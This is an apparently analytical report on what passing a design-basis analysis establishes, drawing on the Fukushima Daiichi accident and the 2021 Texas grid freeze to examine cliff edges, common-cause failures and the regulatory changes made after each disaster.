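At Fukushima Daiichi, an 8 m tsunami would have left the main buildings dry but stopped most of the emergency generators, because the seawater pumps that cooled them stood lower down. Similarly, a well-insulated gas-fired power plant can stop when the wells that supply it freeze. Analyzing only the generators or the power plant would not reveal these weaknesses, and the plant's owner may have no right to inspect the wells.

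The 81% figure includes both units whose owners overstated what they could withstand and units that failed in conditions their ratings didn't cover. Ice on turbine blades accounted for about 32% of the freezing problems in both ERCOT and SPP, while frozen instruments accounted for 34.5% in ERCOT and 14.7% in SPP. Many of the blade-ice failures must have been counted as failures above the design temperature, although a turbine's cut-off temperature was never a claim about ice. Whether an owner overstated what a unit could withstand depends on what the stated temperature meant. If it meant the unit would run at 5°F in any weather, the ice failures showed the claim was false. If it meant 5°F in dry air, the claim may have been true, but it was of little use to a grid operator expecting freezing rain.

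The distinction matters when choosing remedies. FERC and NERC estimated that protecting instruments and wind turbine blades from freezing could have cut by 67% the ERCOT generating capacity affected by freeze-related outages. This would not have required a new forecast of how cold Texas can get.

### When the shaking exceeded the design

Engineers measure earthquake shaking as acceleration, often in gal. One gal is 1 cm/s², and gravity is about 981 gal. Instruments in the basements of the Fukushima Daiichi reactor buildings recorded the strongest shaking in the east–west direction at most units in 2011. The IAEA compares these readings with the original design values and with the ones that TEPCO had recalculated by 2008, which were higher at every unit except Unit 6:

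| Unit | Recorded (gal) | 2008 design value (gal) | Original design value (gal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 447 | 489 | 245 |
| 2 | 550 | 438 | 250 |
| 3 | 507 | 441 | 275 |
| 4 | 319 | 445 | 283 |
| 5 | 548 | 452 | 255 |
| 6 | 444 | 448 | 500 |

East–west shaking exceeded the 2008 values by 26% at Unit 2, 15% at Unit 3 and 21% at Unit 5. The recorded shaking exceeded the original values at every unit except Unit 6, and was more than double them at Units 2 and 5. North–south and vertical shaking stayed below the 2008 values at every unit.

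The American Nuclear Society judged that an excess of this size would not disable safety systems, and pointed out that these systems worked for about an hour until the tsunami came. That is a short test because a reactor needs cooling for much longer after it shuts down. The readings were also interim, and most of the instruments recorded only 130 to 150 seconds, so they could have missed a later peak.

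Onagawa is better evidence, because its reactors had to keep working after the wave. Shaking at the base of each of the three reactor buildings exceeded the design value in at least one direction, by up to 12%, but all three reactors reached cold shutdown. At Fukushima Daini and Tokai Daini, the shaking stayed well below the revised design values.

The excess was much larger at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's plant on the other side of Japan, in July 2007. Instruments at the base of Unit 1 recorded 680 gal against a design value of 273. A transformer outside Unit 3 caught fire, but the running reactors shut down and their cooling kept working.

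The IAEA credits Japanese design practice for the good results at both plants. Engineers calculated the earthquake load in three ways and used the most demanding result. One of the three was a constant sideways push of 470 gal, based on more than three times the load in ordinary building codes. A building that can withstand such a constant push has considerable margin against a peak lasting a fraction of a second. The original figure of 250 gal therefore greatly understated what Unit 2 could withstand. In the notation above, c was well above d, and the margin came from a different calculation.

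Luck also contributed. In its 1993 licensing documents, TEPCO assumed a magnitude 7.8 earthquake near the plate boundary, 50 km from the site, and treated magnitude 8 earthquakes at the trench as too distant to matter for shaking. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake released about 60 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.8, yet the shaking at the plant was within about 25% of the 2008 values. The IAEA thinks that other earthquake sources in the calculation, including faults on land, and better equations for ground motion may have compensated for underestimating the offshore earthquake. The tsunami estimates had no such compensation, because faults on land do not raise the sea floor.

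Recorded shaking scatters widely around even a good calculation. Unit 3 recorded 507 gal, while Unit 4, on the same site, recorded 319. Fukushima Daini, about 12 km away on similar soil, recorded no more than 277 gal in either horizontal direction. The IAEA found that conventional methods could not predict such differences when an earthquake's fault is about as long as its distance from the plant. A safety margin of a few percent in a design like this would therefore provide very little assurance.

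### The dispute over Unit 1

The commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, doubted that all the safety functions had survived the shaking. It suggested that at Unit 1 the earthquake might have broken a pipe, so that the reactor was losing coolant before the tsunami arrived, and might also have disabled emergency generators. If shaking alone had damaged Unit 1, plants that had never been hit by a tsunami would also need their pipes and generators rechecked, and a higher sea wall would fix only part of the problem.

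TEPCO replied in a progress report on the accident, and the IAEA accepted TEPCO's conclusion that the earthquake had no serious effect on safety. The case is strong for the generators, because recorded data show that they stopped immediately after the seawater pumps did, and the IAEA attributes the loss of the pumps to the tsunami. Shaking could have left a hidden fault that took most of an hour to stop a generator, but it would be an odd coincidence for that to happen just after the pumps failed.

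The IAEA reached a narrower conclusion about the pipes, that no break caused a leak large enough to affect how the accident developed. A small leak is still possible, and the meltdown may have destroyed the evidence. TEPCO also had a great deal to gain from a finding that its plant had withstood the earthquake. Shaking seems unlikely to have caused the accident at Unit 1, but the evidence that it caused no damage there is weaker.

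At Unit 1, it also matters which design value is used. The highest reading there was 460 gal, in the north–south direction, 6% below the revised 2008 value and 88% above the original one. If the commission had been right about the pipe, the failure would have counted as an exceedance under the original value and as a case of overstated capacity under the revised one. TEPCO was still checking the plant against the revised values when the earthquake struck.

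### What a pass establishes

Passing a design-basis analysis means that an installation will keep its safety functions if the hazard is of a kind on the list and no greater than the stated size, the real installation matches the one engineers analysed, and everything it depends on keeps working. When those conditions hold, a pass is very valuable. Fukushima Daiichi shut down its three running reactors and started its emergency generators during the largest earthquake ever recorded in Japan, partly because engineers had calculated decades earlier what shaking would do to the buildings.

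A design-basis analysis is usually weakest in the conditions it assumes. Passing it doesn't show how likely the hazard is to stay below the stated size. A pass is evidence about the plant as drawn, and about the real plant only to the extent that someone has checked it against the drawings. In Texas, about 82% of the companies that declared to ERCOT that they had prepared for winter had at least one unit that stopped or lost output because of freezing. Such a declaration is much weaker evidence than a nuclear design analysis, but both assume that the equipment is in the condition described on paper.

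Exceeding the design basis does not prove that a plant has failed. A reading above the design value is a good reason to stop and inspect a plant, but not to assume that it is damaged. The outcome depends on the distance between d and c, which meeting the design basis does not reveal. IAEA guidance therefore asks owners of existing plants to check for cliff edges just above the design earthquake. At Fukushima Daiichi, the shaking exceeded its revised design value by a quarter without disabling the plant. The IAEA contrasts this with flooding, where even a small excess can let water into a building and cause severe damage. Someone who knew only that the plant met its design basis for both hazards could not have told which one was dangerous.

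## Why damage grew so fast once the limits were passed

A flood 1 m above the design basis might ruin a few pumps or a whole power station, depending on what equipment is at that height. The IAEA defines a cliff edge effect as severely abnormal conditions that follow from "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another" after a small change in a parameter or an input. It defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more parts of a plant because of "a single specific event or cause". If the parts also fail in the same way, as when a flood submerges ten generators, the agency calls it a common-mode failure. A flood that submerges one generator and cuts off another's cooling water causes a common-cause failure but not a common-mode one.

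Common-cause failures often create cliff edges. If ten backups stand at ten different heights, each extra metre of water disables one or two of them, but if they all stand on one floor, none fail until the water reaches it, and then all ten do.

In both disasters, the hazard that disabled the backups also created the need for them. The earthquake that cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power also caused the tsunami, and the cold that stopped Texas power plants also raised demand for heating. Engineers who assume that backups fail at random times will miss this connection.

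### Fukushima Daiichi: how the power was lost

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fuel is still radioactive. Cooling equipment has to remove that heat for days, and most of that equipment needed electricity.

Seven transmission lines connected the site to the grid. Six of them ran to the same substation, and several shared pylons. One line was unavailable on 11 March because its switching equipment was under maintenance. The earthquake disabled the other six by damaging circuit breakers, causing electrical arcs on the lines and bringing down a pylon that carried both lines to Units 5 and 6. The IAEA found that the plant formally met the requirement for redundant lines, but that the lines had little independence from one another.

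The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators. One was out of service for inspection, and the other 12 started automatically. The tsunami hit the seawater pumps first because they stood on the low strip beside the sea. TEPCO had protected them only up to about 6 m, and the water submerged their motors. Ten of the 13 generators used seawater to cool their engines, so losing the pumps would have disabled them even if their rooms had stayed dry. The water then crossed the higher ground, at 10 m, and ran into the basements of the turbine buildings.

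| Generators | Cooling | What disabled them |
|---|---|---|
| Six at Units 1–4, in turbine-building basements | Seawater | Water in the generator rooms |
| Four at Units 5 and 6, in basements | Seawater | Loss of the seawater pumps |
| Two (2B and 4B), on the ground floor of a shared building | Air | Water in the switchboards, which were in that building's basement |
| One (6B), on the ground floor of its own building | Air | Nothing |

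TEPCO had added the three air-cooled generators in the 1990s to prepare for severe accidents. It chose air cooling because the seawater system had no spare capacity, not to protect against floods.

Switchgear, the cabinets of switches that send power to pumps and valves, was the next weakness. The tsunami wetted all the main 6.9 kV switchgear at the six units except for three sets in the Unit 6 reactor building, so Units 1 to 5 could not have used power from a generator or an outside line even if one had been available. Water also ruined most of the lower-voltage panels, so workers later had few places to connect portable supplies.

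The last source of power was the batteries, which ran the instruments and the controls of valves and steam-driven pumps. They could last at least 8 to 10 hours. The tsunami flooded the batteries at Units 1, 2 and 4, which were in the basement. Unit 3's batteries were half a floor higher, stayed dry and kept working.

Safety researchers had known since the 1970s that a plant could lose all its alternating-current power, from both the grid and its generators. At some plants this accounted for close to half of the estimated chance of core damage. Regulators in several countries responded by requiring plants to cope for a fixed time, typically on batteries that last 4 to 8 hours, but they generally did not consider a plant that lost its batteries too. The assumption that battery power would be available for the first few hours was in effect a further design basis, and it failed at three units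 within minutes.

### Cooling without electricity

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor flowed through a tank of water, condensed and ran back by gravity. The condenser could work for about ten hours without a refill. It started automatically at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake, but it could cool the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C an hour, so the operators shut it off and then opened and closed one valve to control the pressure. The valve happened to be closed when the tsunami arrived, and without power they could not reopen it.

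The condenser's control logic may have made things worse. It signaled the valves to close whenever it lost battery power, because without power it could not detect a broken pipe. Closing the valves is the safe response to a broken pipe, but if the pipes are intact, it shuts off the cooling. The valves' final positions are unknown because nobody has fully established the order in which Unit 1 lost its power supplies.

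Unit 2 had a pump driven by steam from the reactor, and the operators had started it before the tsunami. It ran for nearly three days without any control power, far longer than expected. Seawater in the basement probably helped by cooling the pool where the pump released its steam. Nobody has determined why the pump stopped.

At Unit 3, a similar pump ran for about 20 hours, and then a larger one took over. The crew made the batteries last longer by adjusting the flow instead of letting the pumps stop and restart. On 13 March they switched off the larger pump to change over to a diesel fire pump, which could inject water only at low pressure. They then failed to open the relief valves that would have lowered the pressure, and the steam-driven pumps would not restart because the batteries were empty. Within two hours the reactor was back at full pressure with no water going in.

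Fire pumps and fire engines could have cooled all three reactors, but only after the pressure inside came down. Lowering the pressure meant opening relief valves, which needed battery power and compressed air. The instruments and pump controls also depended on the batteries, so a battery failure could disable them and the valves together.

The loss of instruments also misdirected the response. Workers revived some gauges with car batteries, but the water-level readings were probably too high because water had boiled away in the gauges' reference pipes. On 15 March, hydrogen blew up the Unit 4 building, although its reactor held no fuel. The operators suspected that the used fuel in the unit's storage pool had overheated, and workers put a great deal of effort into getting water into the pools, including dropping it from helicopters at Unit 3. The hydrogen had come from Unit 3 through shared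 vent pipes, and the water in the pools had never fallen to the level of the fuel.

### Units 5 and 6

Generator 6B stayed in service because it was air-cooled, its building kept the water out, and its switchgear stayed dry. Generators 2B and 4B were also air-cooled and dry, but they supplied no power because their switchboards were flooded.

Workers laid temporary cables from Unit 6 to Unit 5 and recharged Unit 5's batteries. The tsunami had disabled the seawater pumps needed to remove heat here too, so they installed temporary submersible pumps. Some of the original pumps were barely damaged. Those serving another Unit 6 generator restarted on 18 March without repair, and the generator ran again the next day.

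The IAEA attributes the survival of generator 6B to its cooling method, its location and its dry switchgear. Higher ground and the lower heat of two reactors that were already shut down also helped. At Units 1 to 3, a similar generator would at least have kept the instruments and valves working.

### Ten backups in one flood zone

Nuclear designers usually have to show that a safety system still works after any one component fails. Two generators per unit pass this test because either can do the job alone, but the test does not cover a single cause that disables both. The IAEA found no comprehensive evaluation of common-cause failures in the design of the emergency power supply, and thought such an evaluation could have identified the supply's vulnerability to flooding.

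Suppose that a plant has ten backups, that any one of them is enough, and that each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail together is

0.01^10 = 10^−20

No real machines are that independent, since they share manufacturers, fuel and repair crews. The number is only what the multiplication gives. Now put all ten at one flood level that has a yearly exceedance probability of 0.1%, and suppose that the plant needs its backups once a year and also in any such flood. With n backups, the yearly chance of losing all of them is

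P = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01^n

| Backups in the flood zone | Yearly chance of losing all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% |
| 2 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.1001% |
| 10 | 0.1000% |

The second backup helps a great deal, but the other eight add almost no protection. Solving 0.01^n = 0.001 gives n = 1.5, so the ten backups are worth about one and a half independent ones, and buying more generators for the same basement is nearly a waste of money.

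Adding an eleventh backup, placed on a hill and also with a 1% chance of failing, reduces the yearly chance of total loss to 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Over 40 years that is 0.04%, compared with 3.9% without it. The added backup doesn't need to be more reliable than the others, as long as the flood can't reach it or anything it depends on.

### Texas: frozen plants and falling gas supply

In Texas the cold hit the power plants at the same time as the gas wells that supplied them. It froze much more at the plants than the instruments and wind turbine blades already described. Frozen steam valves tripped a 262 MW gas unit, ice on a condenser stopped a 474 MW gas unit, and frozen valves and drains kept a 749 MW unit from starting.

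Gas wells bring up water along with the gas, and in severe cold the water freezes in the pipes. Wells began to fail around 7 February, a week before the blackouts. Some owners closed wells early to protect them. Icy roads kept trucks from emptying the tanks that collect the water, and a well shuts down automatically when its tank is full. At the lowest point, Texas gas production was 70% below its January average, compared with a 22% fall in the 2011 freeze.

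Besides the 44.2% of outages due to freezing at the generating units themselves, FERC and NERC attribute 31.4% to fuel problems and 21% to mechanical or electrical faults, which also became more common as temperatures fell. Gas supply made up 87% of the fuel category, which comes to

0.87 × 31.4% ≈ 27.3%

of all outages. Secondary accounts sometimes give 87% as the share of all outages that gas supply caused, which overstates it about threefold. Another easy mistake is to confuse gas supply with gas-fired plants. About 58% of the units that had outages burned gas, but many of them failed because their own equipment froze.

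These are percentages of outages, not megawatts, across all three grid areas. In ERCOT alone, freezing caused about 48% of outages. The percentages also understate the role of the cold, because a plant that ran out of gas when a well froze counts as a fuel problem.

### The loop between gas and electricity

When ERCOT orders load shedding, local electricity companies choose which circuits to switch off. They had lists of critical customers whose power should stay on, such as hospitals and police stations, but most of the gas production and processing facilities that investigators surveyed were not protected. Some companies therefore cut power to facilities that supplied gas to power plants, which reduced electricity generation further. ERCOT had not anticipated this because it does not carry out the disconnections itself.

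In principle such a loop can run away. If shedding 1 MW of load eventually costs the grid g MW of generation, the operator must shed another g MW, which costs g² MW, and so on. An initial shortfall of S then grows to

S / (1 − g)

With g = 0.1 the total is 11% higher than S, and with g = 0.5 it is twice S. At g = 1 the total grows without limit. Nobody has measured g for Texas, and FERC and NERC say the effect of load shedding on gas supply is unknown because ice was bringing down power lines during the same days.

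The evidence suggests that the loop made the shortage worse but did not start it. Weather and freezing account for 58% of the fall in gas production, while loss of power from all causes accounts for 23.5% in one passage of their report and 21.5% in another. At gas-processing plants, lost power accounted for 15% of the decline on 14 February, before any load shedding, and 21% on 17 February.

The investigators also report that 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems already had them before load shedding began, and that 32% had them both before and after. It is unclear whether the 32% is part of the 60%. If it is, 40% of these units first ran short after load shedding began, and if not, 8% did. The higher figure would be substantial, though the cold was still freezing wells during those days.

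### Four minutes and 23 seconds

US grids run at a frequency of 60 Hz. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops, so operators watch it as a measure of balance. In the early hours of 15 February, generators in Texas failed faster than ERCOT could disconnect customers:

| Time (a.m.) | Frequency (Hz) | Load shedding ordered so far (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 | 1,000 |
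| 1:26 | 60.001 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:54 | 59.304 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306, rising to 59.401 | 8,500 |
| 2:02 | above 60 | 10,500 |

The first order seemed to work. Then five generators, with a combined 1,712 MW, failed or ran down to zero between 1:44 and 1:49.

Relays on many generators disconnect them if the frequency stays below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, because running too slowly can damage a turbine. The frequency fell below that level at 1:51 and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was still running, would have disconnected. ERCOT would have gone immediately from a severe shortage to a possible total blackout, even if the frequency had not fallen any further.

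A total blackout was likely but not certain, because ERCOT also has automatic load shedding, which starts disconnecting customers in blocks when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz. The first block is 5% of demand, and the blocks must total at least 25%. At that hour 25% was roughly 15,000 MW, less than the 17,000 MW at risk. FERC and NERC warn that a sudden automatic cut can itself make the frequency or voltage overshoot and trip more generators, and that only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would have spread.

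The grid had also become more fragile as its reserves ran out. At 1:18, the loss of a 133 MW generator, normally a minor event, lowered the frequency by about 0.03 Hz. When a 23 MW unit failed two minutes later, the frequency fell about two-thirds faster per megawatt lost, though the second measurement is based on a change of only 0.004 Hz.

### Outages that could not be rotated

Rolling blackouts are bearable if each group of customers loses power for only an hour or so at a time. Rotation stops working when too much load has to be off at once. By the evening of 15 February, ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding, about 28% of its record winter peak. Local companies also had to reserve at least 25% of load for automatic shedding and spare their critical customers, which limited the load they could rotate.

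If circuits with critical customers carry 20% of the load (an invented figure), 55% is left to rotate. With 28% off at any time, each household in the rotation has no power about half the time. If the critical share is 50%, as it might be in a district with several hospitals, only 25% is left, which is less than the 28% that must be shed. Every household on those remaining circuits then has no power until the emergency ends.

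Operators responded by switching off circuits reserved for automatic load shedding. This let them cut more load, but it weakened the protection they would have needed if the frequency had collapsed again.

The neighbouring SPP grid had an average of 20,000 MW of generation unavailable over four days, but it shed at most 2,718 MW of load, for just over four hours in total. At the peak, SPP and MISO imported nearly 13,000 MW from eastern states outside the cold, while ERCOT could import at most 1,220 MW. The imports limited the damage in SPP, as generator 6B did at Units 5 and 6. When a neighbour restricted those imports, SPP had to cut customers off within hours or minutes. Stronger connections would not have covered all of ERCOT's shortfall, however, because sending power to Texas would probably have left less for SPP and MISO.

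### What a cliff edge costs

The expected yearly loss from flooding is the damage each extra metre of water adds, multiplied by the chance that the flood gets that high, summed over all the metres. Suppose a plant has a 0.1% chance each year of a flood above its design basis, and this chance halves with each metre above that level. Total destruction costs 10 trillion yen. If the plant degrades gradually, each metre above the design basis destroys another tenth of its value. If it has a cliff edge at the design basis, any flood above that level destroys everything.

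The plant with the cliff edge has an expected loss of 0.001 × 10 trillion, or 10 billion yen a year. For the gradual plant the sum is

1 trillion × 0.001 × (1 − 2^−10) / ln 2 ≈ 1.4 billion yen a year

so the cliff edge makes the same hazard about seven times as expensive. The result changes if the cliff edge is higher up, or if large floods are less rare than the owner thinks:

| Plant | Chance halves every 1 m | Chance halves every 3 m |
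|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge at the design basis | 10.0 billion | 10.0 billion |
| Gradual damage | 1.4 billion | 3.9 billion |
| Cliff edge 3 m above the design basis | 1.3 billion | 5.0 billion |

With 3 m of margin, the plant with a cliff edge does slightly better than the gradual one if large floods are as rare as assumed, but worse if they are more common. Margin can therefore make up for a cliff edge only if the frequency of very large floods is estimated well, and such estimates are usually poor. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), an engineering firm's summary of an IAEA publication, lists enough margin to avoid cliff edges among the lessons of Fukushima, along with independence between levels of defence.

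The calculation also leaves out the time that gradual damage gives people to respond. At Unit 1, the operators lost nearly everything within minutes, while at Unit 3 they had working batteries for more than a day. Unit 3 melted down anyway, so the extra time helped little without a way to restore power or get water in at low pressure.

### When removing the edge costs too much

Some cliff edges exist for good reasons, and others, such as water freezing at 32°F, can't be removed. TEPCO put most of its generators on the lowest floor because heavy, vibrating machines are safest in an earthquake on the building's foundation. It put the seawater pumps low because they draw water reliably only if they are near sea level. Raising either would have reduced some flood risk but added another risk. Removing the frequency relays from a generator might turn a blackout of days into one of months if the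 turbine broke.

Engineers often cannot remove a cliff edge at an acceptable cost, or at all, but that does little to justify letting every safeguard fail at the same one. Putting Unit 3's batteries half a floor higher than Unit 1's kept them dry and probably cost very little. In Texas, the relays that disconnect generators started timing at 59.4 Hz, but automatic load shedding started only at 59.3 Hz, so the frequency could stay between the two long enough for the generators to disconnect. It stayed there for more than four minutes. Starting the automatic cuts at a higher frequency would need little new equipment, but it would also cut off some customers in emergencies that operators could have handled.

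The objection is stronger for a finished plant. TEPCO had already paid for generators 2B and 4B, and putting their two switchboards upstairs when it built the shared building would have added little to the cost. By 2008 that would not have been enough, because the main switchgear of Units 1 to 4 was also in places the tsunami later flooded. Protecting all of it, along with the batteries and some way to remove heat, would have been a major project in a working power station.

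An owner can reasonably accept a cliff edge if the hazard is very unlikely to reach it. The owner must first know where the edge is, and finding it requires a study of the plant but no construction. TEPCO could have found the edge at Fukushima Daiichi by asking what would still work if water covered the 10 m ground, and from 2008 it had a calculation in which a tsunami flooded that ground.

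## What was required after the two disasters

After an event exceeds a design basis, regulators can raise the basis, or they can require preparations for the next event that exceeds it. Raising the basis works only if somebody estimates the hazard better than TEPCO and ERCOT did. Preparations require less knowledge of the hazard, because a portable pump is as useful after a 16 m flood as after a 12 m one. But the equipment has to work after what may be decades of disuse, and crews may have to connect it in the dark. Nuclear regulators asked for both, while regulators of the Texas grid mostly set a design basis where there had been none.

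### Japan, the IAEA and Europe

Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in September 2012, and the NRA's standards for power reactors took effect in July 2013. Owners must now assume a tsunami larger than any on record at the site. They must build sea walls to the same earthquake class as the reactor's most important safety systems, because a wall that collapsed in the earthquake could not stop the tsunami that follows. They must also check whether nearby faults have moved in the past 120,000 years or so, or 400,000 where the geology is unclear. At Onagawa, Tohoku Electric raised its design tsunami from 13.6 m to 23.1 m and built a wall 29 m high.

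The 2013 standards also cover accidents beyond the design basis. Plants must keep generator trucks and mobile pumps away from the reactor buildings, and boiling-water reactors need filtered vents to release pressure. Existing plants must meet these requirements before they restart, and restarts have been slow. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 15 have resumed operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

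In IAEA standards, design extension conditions are accidents beyond the design basis that designers must still consider. Some, such as a long loss of all alternating-current power, involve little damage to the fuel, and others involve a melted core. Designers may analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones they use inside the design basis, so a plant can pass with less margin. To address cliff edges, the agency added a requirement in 2016 that the equipment that ultimately prevents a large release must have an adequate margin against natural hazards above the design level. These standards bind a country only if it adopts them.

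The European stress tests of 2011–12 came closest to the study that TEPCO never did. Plant operators in the EU, Switzerland and Ukraine had to increase an assumed earthquake or flood until something essential failed, then report what failed and at what level. They also had to assume that the plant had lost its power and cooling water, whatever the cause, and work out how long the crew would have before the fuel was damaged. Experts from other countries reviewed the results but visited only some of the sites, so they relied heavily on the operators' own analysis. The tests had no pass mark. The European Commission put the cost of the resulting improvements at €30–200 million per reactor. France prepared the most, with a set of hardened emergency equipment at each plant and a national team that can reach any site within 24 hours.

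### Portable equipment in the United States

In March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, ordered plants to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at the same time. The order did not depend on any particular flood height or earthquake. The industry called its response FLEX. In 2019 the NRC made the requirement permanent as 10 CFR 50.155.

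Under FLEX, operators start with installed equipment such as steam-driven pumps and batteries. They then connect portable pumps and generators, which are stored on site, at points prepared in advance. A plant typically keeps one more set of this portable equipment than it has reactors. Depots in Memphis and Phoenix can send more equipment within about 24 hours. The prepared connections matter as much as the equipment, since workers at Fukushima Daiichi had few usable panels to connect to.

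Whether FLEX works still depends partly on the size of the hazard. The rule requires owners to protect the portable equipment against natural hazards "equivalent in magnitude" to those in the plant's design basis. NRC staff had drafted a stronger requirement based on the higher flood and earthquake estimates that many plants calculated after 2011. The commissioners voted three to two to remove it, and the majority preferred to deal with the new estimates plant by plant. A flood well above the design basis could therefore reach the stored FLEX equipment too. The industry's guidance also assumes that the plant's batteries survive, but three units at Fukushima Daiichi lost theirs.

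A small extension of the earlier flood calculation shows how much the store matters. Let q be the yearly chance of a flood that disables all the installed backups, s the chance that such a flood also destroys the portable equipment, and f the chance that the crew fails to connect it in time. The yearly chance of losing everything is

P = q × (s + (1 − s) × f)

With q = 0.1% and f = 10%, the chance is 1 in 10,000 if the store is always safe. If three in ten floods also reach the store, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,700. Better drills that cut f to 1% would lower it only to about 1 in 3,300, while moving the store uphill would recover most of the benefit. These inputs are invented, but at any plausible values the store's location limits what training can achieve.

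### The US rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations in Executive Order 14300. The largest proposal so far came on 1 July 2026 and contains 17 measures, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. None of the measures summarized in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* is a change to 10 CFR 50.155.

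The FLEX requirement appears to be intact as of autumn 2026. In October the NRC finalized what it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. That change concerns the reuse of test data from government reactor projects. Other proposals are still open. *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) reports another overhaul of licensing and oversight, which the NRC announced on 11 September.

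The July proposal would, however, change the regulatory basis for FLEX. It would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the regulations, and according to NRC staff slides, the definitions would depend on how often the initiating event happens. Frequency is a clearer test than an engineer's sense of what is credible, but its reliability depends on the estimate. Under the figures in TEPCO's 2006 trial study, a tsunami above 10 m would have counted as beyond the design basis.

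The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* lists the rule on airliner crashes, which are beyond-design-basis events, among the regulations that the NRC proposes to let expire on 8 January 2027. The agency considers these regulations unnecessary to its legal mission, and many of them obsolete or duplicative. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told POWER that the July package would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Some conservatism surely is unnecessary, but a reformer in 2005 might well have wanted to remove the crude extra design load that helped the buildings at Fukushima Daiichi withstand the earthquake.

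The NRC also needs people to check compliance with whatever rules remain. FedScoop reports that the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time posts, and that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the staff who had left were the most senior and experienced.

### Texas sets a temperature

The Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 3 in the spring after the blackouts, and the governor signed it in June 2021. The law requires power plants, transmission companies and the gas facilities that supply power plants to prepare for weather emergencies, which had been only a recommendation for three decades. A violation can cost up to $1 million a day.

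The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, wrote the rules for power plants in two steps. For the first winter, owners had to fix whatever had failed in February 2021 and carry out the recommendations from 2011. A second rule, adopted in 2022, requires owners to take measures that can reasonably be expected to keep a plant running at the 95th percentile of the lowest 72-hour average wind chill in its part of the state.

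That standard accounts for wind and for how long the cold lasts, which the temperatures that owners had stated before 2021 did not. Wind chill is an odd measure for machinery, since it describes heat loss from human skin, but it does distinguish a windy night from a calm one.

If the percentile refers to the coldest spell of each year, the standard is a 1-in-20-year cold spell, and a plant that runs for 40 years has an 87% chance of facing a colder one. Dessler estimated that the 2021 storm was a 1-in-75-year event. The rule should prevent most repeats of the failures at temperatures that owners had claimed their plants could withstand, but it does not by itself require a plant to survive another storm like Uri.

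The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, requires critical gas facilities to identify themselves so that local electricity companies keep supplying them during load shedding. This addresses the loop in which power cuts reduce the gas supply to power plants, which then generate less electricity. Critical gas facilities must also winterize.

Enforcement is the biggest practical change. Before 2021, staff visited at most 80 units a year and could only make suggestions. In *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop*, Kezell (2026), who runs ERCOT's inspection programme, counts 4,588 inspections from the winter of 2021–22 to that of 2025–26. About two-thirds were at power plants and other resources, and the rest were at transmission facilities. In the second winter, inspectors gave 75 facilities extra time to fix a fault, or about one for every ten inspections. The number fell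 to 12, then 5, then none over the next three winters. Inspectors can check whether a heating cable is in place and working, but they cannot test whether the whole plant will run in a storm until one comes.

### The federal temperature and December 1989

NERC's cold-weather rules began with changes to its emergency-operations standard, EOP-011. The version FERC approved in August 2021 required generator owners to write cold-weather plans and state the lowest temperatures at which their units could operate. Later versions require grid operators to spare critical gas facilities when they shed load and, as far as they can, to avoid manually cutting circuits reserved for automatic load shedding.

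A separate standard, EOP-012, now sets the duties of generator owners, using an "Extreme Cold Weather Temperature". The first version defined this as the lowest 0.2 percentile of hourly temperatures in December, January and February since 1 January 2000, as quoted in *BC Hydro Generating Facilities Cold Weather Preparedness* (Bonilla, 2024). NERC's *Calculating Extreme Cold Weather Temperature* (2024), a guide written while the agency was drafting the current version, EOP-012-3, uses the same percentile. Because the records start in 2000, the calculation leaves out December 1989, when Houston was colder than in 2021. New units must be able to run for 12 hours at the Extreme Cold Weather Temperature in a 20 mph wind.

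One advantage of a fixed starting date over ERCOT's old 15-year window is that February 2021 will never drop out of the data. How much leaving out 1989 weakens the standard depends on the percentile. A winter has about 2,170 hours, so 0.2% allows about 4.3 colder hours per winter on average. NERC's guide gives the example of 50,000 hourly values, or 23 winters, in which the coldest 100 hours fall at or below the limit. All 100 hours, more than four days' worth, could come from a single storm.

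Starting the record in December 1989 would add about ten winters and another 45 permitted hours. The limit would become colder only where those winters had more than 45 hours below the present limit. That may be true in Houston, where 1989 was so severe, but elsewhere the limit might change little or even rise, because most of the added winters were mild. The same arithmetic weakens the rule over time. After 50 winters the allowance will be about 217 hours, and if no storm like Uri has returned by then, the calculated temperature will have gradually risen.

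A standard based on the lowest temperature on record would not have this problem, and FERC and NERC recommended one for new plants in 2011. Owners would object that one freak or faulty reading could then set the cost of a plant. A percentile is less sensitive to bad data, but the 0.2% figure determines how many cold hours the standard leaves out, and that choice matters more than the choice of starting year.

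### Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, was the strongest storm test of the ERCOT grid in the past two years. It brought several days of cold to the whole region and ice or snow to the northern half. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no energy emergency, no request for customers to save power and no systemwide outages, though ice on lines and falling trees cut off power to some customers locally.

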